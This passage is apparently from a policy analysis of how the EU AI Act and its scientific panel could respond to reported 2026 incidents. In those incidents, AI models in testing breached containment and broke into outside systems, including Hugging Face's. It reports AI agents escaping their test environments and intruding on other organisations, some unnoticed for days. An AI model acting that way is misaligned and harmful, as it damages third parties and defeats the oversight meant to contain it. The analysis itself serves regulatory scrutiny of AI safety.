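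The Union-level half of the requirement is harder to meet, because Hugging Face is an American platform and a break-in at one company is not obviously a danger to the EU. But the alert would also concern what could happen next. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, so an attacker who tampered with them could harm users in many countries. A model that breaks into one company's systems during a test might also break into a European hospital's.

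It is unclear how far the incidents of 2026 reached into Europe. The civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the EU was affected. Clear confirmation would make an alert easier to defend, but an alert would still be possible if the EU was not affected.

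The providers could reasonably have argued that the danger came from a badly isolated test, not from the model, and that customers use the model under different conditions. But businesses increasingly give agents similar freedom by letting them use tools and the internet, and the panel would have needed only a reason to suspect that the same behaviour could occur there.

A more practical problem is that an alert has to identify the model. According to Tech Policy Press, two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face. The panel would have had to find out which was responsible, or send an alert about each and explain how they had worked together. Outsiders would struggle to do either without OpenAI's records.

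### What an alert would have added

The Commission already knew of the incidents because the companies had reported them, so the clearest effect of an alert would have been on timing. If the panel had sent a complete alert on 3 August, the day after it gained the power to do so, the AI Office would have had to choose a first step by 17 August. That is a week before the general requests went out and about eight weeks before Euronews reported formal requests about the incidents.

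This comparison is too favorable to the alert. The Office could have met the deadline by deciding to send the same general questions, or postponed it by asking the panel for more details. The panel was also unlikely to get 31 votes in the first days of August, because it was two months old and probably had no voting rules yet.

An alert could have been more useful if it had covered something the companies' reports left out. A company that reports an incident describes what happened in its own tests and has little reason to speculate about whether the models it sells would do the same. Panel members could have asked whether they would. If they had found signs of similar behaviour in a model already on the EU market, they would have given the Office a reason to test that model instead of only reading a company's account of an accident.

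The Office would also have had to take advice from three panel members once it decided to act, but it consulted the panel anyway.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The lawyers Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times described the Hugging Face breach as falling into a murky area for the same reason.

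The exemption is in Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. On the lawyers' reading, Article 55 does not apply to a model that a company is still testing and has never released, however badly the test goes. The company might be liable under other laws, such as those on computer crime, but the AI Office could not fine it for poor risk mitigation.

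Virkkunen takes the opposite view. She told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. Article 55 gives her some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. That word would seem to have little purpose if the Act did not apply before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model also gives her some support, because it can arise before training is finished.

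The lawyers answer that a risk can stem from development and appear only after release, for example when a company trains a model on data that teaches it to deceive users. On that reading, "development" describes where a risk comes from, and the duty to deal with it still begins with the sale. Article 2(8) also limits the scope of the whole Act, so a single word in Article 55 may not override it.

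Another possible reply relies on the end of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. This exception does not fit an accident well, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that has broken into another company is operating in the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan to test their models on other people's computers. The exception does show that the legislators wanted more protection once a test affects outsiders.

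The Commission's position is much stronger if the model was already on the market, because a company that runs a new test on a model it sells can't easily describe this as activity "prior to" the sale. The outcome of the dispute may therefore depend on which models were involved in each incident and when the company released them. Those facts would also determine whether the panel could have issued an alert about those models.

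Even if the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the incidents can still be evidence about released ones, because a company usually has one safety framework and one safety team for both. If its staff did not notice for days that a test had escaped, the Office could fairly ask whether they would notice a customer's agent doing the same. The Office may request information it needs to assess compliance, and its powers clearly cover the compliance of models on sale. The exemption is therefore a weaker objection to the Commission's questions than to a fine.

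On balance, the text supports the lawyers' reading for a model that a company has never released, and the Commission's reading for one that it has. No court has ruled on either point. The drawback of the lawyers' reading is that a company could escape supervision of its most capable model by keeping it in testing for longer. The exemption exists to protect research, but applying the duties in Article 55 before release would not burden the average university laboratory, because they fall on only a few large companies.

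### Whether companies must report such incidents

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel, and the article appeared ten days after the panel's special meeting.

If they are right that the incident was reportable, at least one duty in Article 55 applied to something that happened during a test, which would weaken the broadest version of the lawyers' argument. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but this does not prove that it had to, because a company may also report something as a precaution or to stay on good terms with a regulator.

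A future case could fall outside the duty because a serious incident requires actual harm. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and spends an hour in a power company's network before engineers shut it down. Nothing breaks and nobody loses money. Although this may be the company's most important warning of the year, on a strict reading it is not a serious incident.

A gap like this matters because the panel can issue an alert about a near miss only if it hears of one. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, so the panel's members could read about them. If another company kept quiet, the panel would have to learn of an incident from the victim, a whistleblower or the AI Office. The Commission's demand that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose every case in which their models had breached containment partly closes the gap, but only for those two companies.

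If Herbosch later worked on a case about the same incident, a provider might cite the article as a sign that he had already made up his mind. That objection would probably fail, since a published legal opinion is not a financial interest, but the secretariat could avoid it by choosing someone else.

### Influence without an alert

The panel's questions went beyond the July incidents to how the companies manage risk. The Commission asked what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. The Office thus moved from scrutinizing a dangerous model to scrutinizing a possibly inadequate safety framework, without any publicly reported alert.

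The answers could help it tell whether staff had ignored a framework or the framework itself had a gap, for instance by showing whether a rule about sealing test environments is new. The number of breaches matters too. One escape in thousands of tests could be bad luck, but a dozen with the same cause would be hard to explain if the framework was sound and staff followed it.

The Office should be careful about treating every change as an admission of fault. Any responsible company will tighten its rules after an accident, even if the company was not at fault. If the Commission used a company's long list of improvements against it, the next company would have a reason to improve less or to write less down.

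Contributing questions was much easier for the panel than issuing an alert. The members could suggest what a competent expert would want to know without deciding whether the Act covers models in testing. As far as the public record shows, they also didn't need 31 votes or a written case against a model.

The disadvantage of this kind of influence is that it depends on the AI Office, which decides whether to ask the panel for questions, which ones to use and when to send them. The Office has no deadline for acting on a suggestion and doesn't have to inform the Board. This caused no visible problem in autumn 2026 because the Office and the panel were evidently interested in the same incidents. An alert would matter more if panel members were worried about a model that the Office did not want to investigate.

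Outsiders also can't judge how much the panel contributed. The Commission has published a one-sentence summary of the questions, but not the requests or the companies' replies. Panel members might have written most of the questions or only added a few at the end. It is also not public whether any members have seen the replies, and they would find it hard to tell whether their questions worked without seeing them.

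### Whether enforcement has been strong enough

The Commission maintains that its existing rules are sufficient. When technology companies criticised the Act as outdated, Virkkunen replied that its drafters had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring of models. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports a similar argument that the law is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks or face huge fines or even bans. Virkkunen told Reuters that the scientific panel's recommendations would also inform the Commission's guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long that should take.

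This is a fair defence of the law as written, apart from the uncertainty about testing. It is a less convincing defence of enforcement, because a power to ban a model does not deter anyone who expects the Commission not to use it. By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluation, fine or restriction under these rules.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like. Uuk's newsletter of 6 October reports his comments and summarises the New York Times' finding that shortages of staff and money and fears about competitiveness had held the Act back. The newspaper called the law, which had once looked like a blueprint for other countries, a cautionary tale.

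The complaint about pace is only partly fair. The Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to do so, which is quick for a public authority. Its response to the July incidents was slower. Officials were considering a formal follow-up at the end of July, and the first report of one appeared about eleven weeks later. In the meantime, the Office received documents from both companies, which it then judged insufficient. With so few safety staff, it may not have been able to move much faster.

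Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined the organisations behind the open letter. They urge EU leaders to make sure that the Commission follows its information requests with further steps where necessary, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They also support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

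The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate the complaint that the system relies on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission asked the companies that run the tests how often models had breached containment. It can fine them for a misleading answer, but only if it discovers that the answer was misleading.

The Office does have some ways to check. Organisations that suffered a break-in may have their own logs, and employees can use the whistleblower tool. The Office could also compare the two companies' replies. If one reported 20 breaches and the other two, despite running similar tests, the Office would have good reason to ask the second how it looks for them. But a breach that no outsider noticed may appear only in the developer's own records, and if models are becoming harder to monitor, the developer may have missed it too. More questions would not solve that, so the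 Commission would have to examine the records itself or test the models. Panel members could help it do both.
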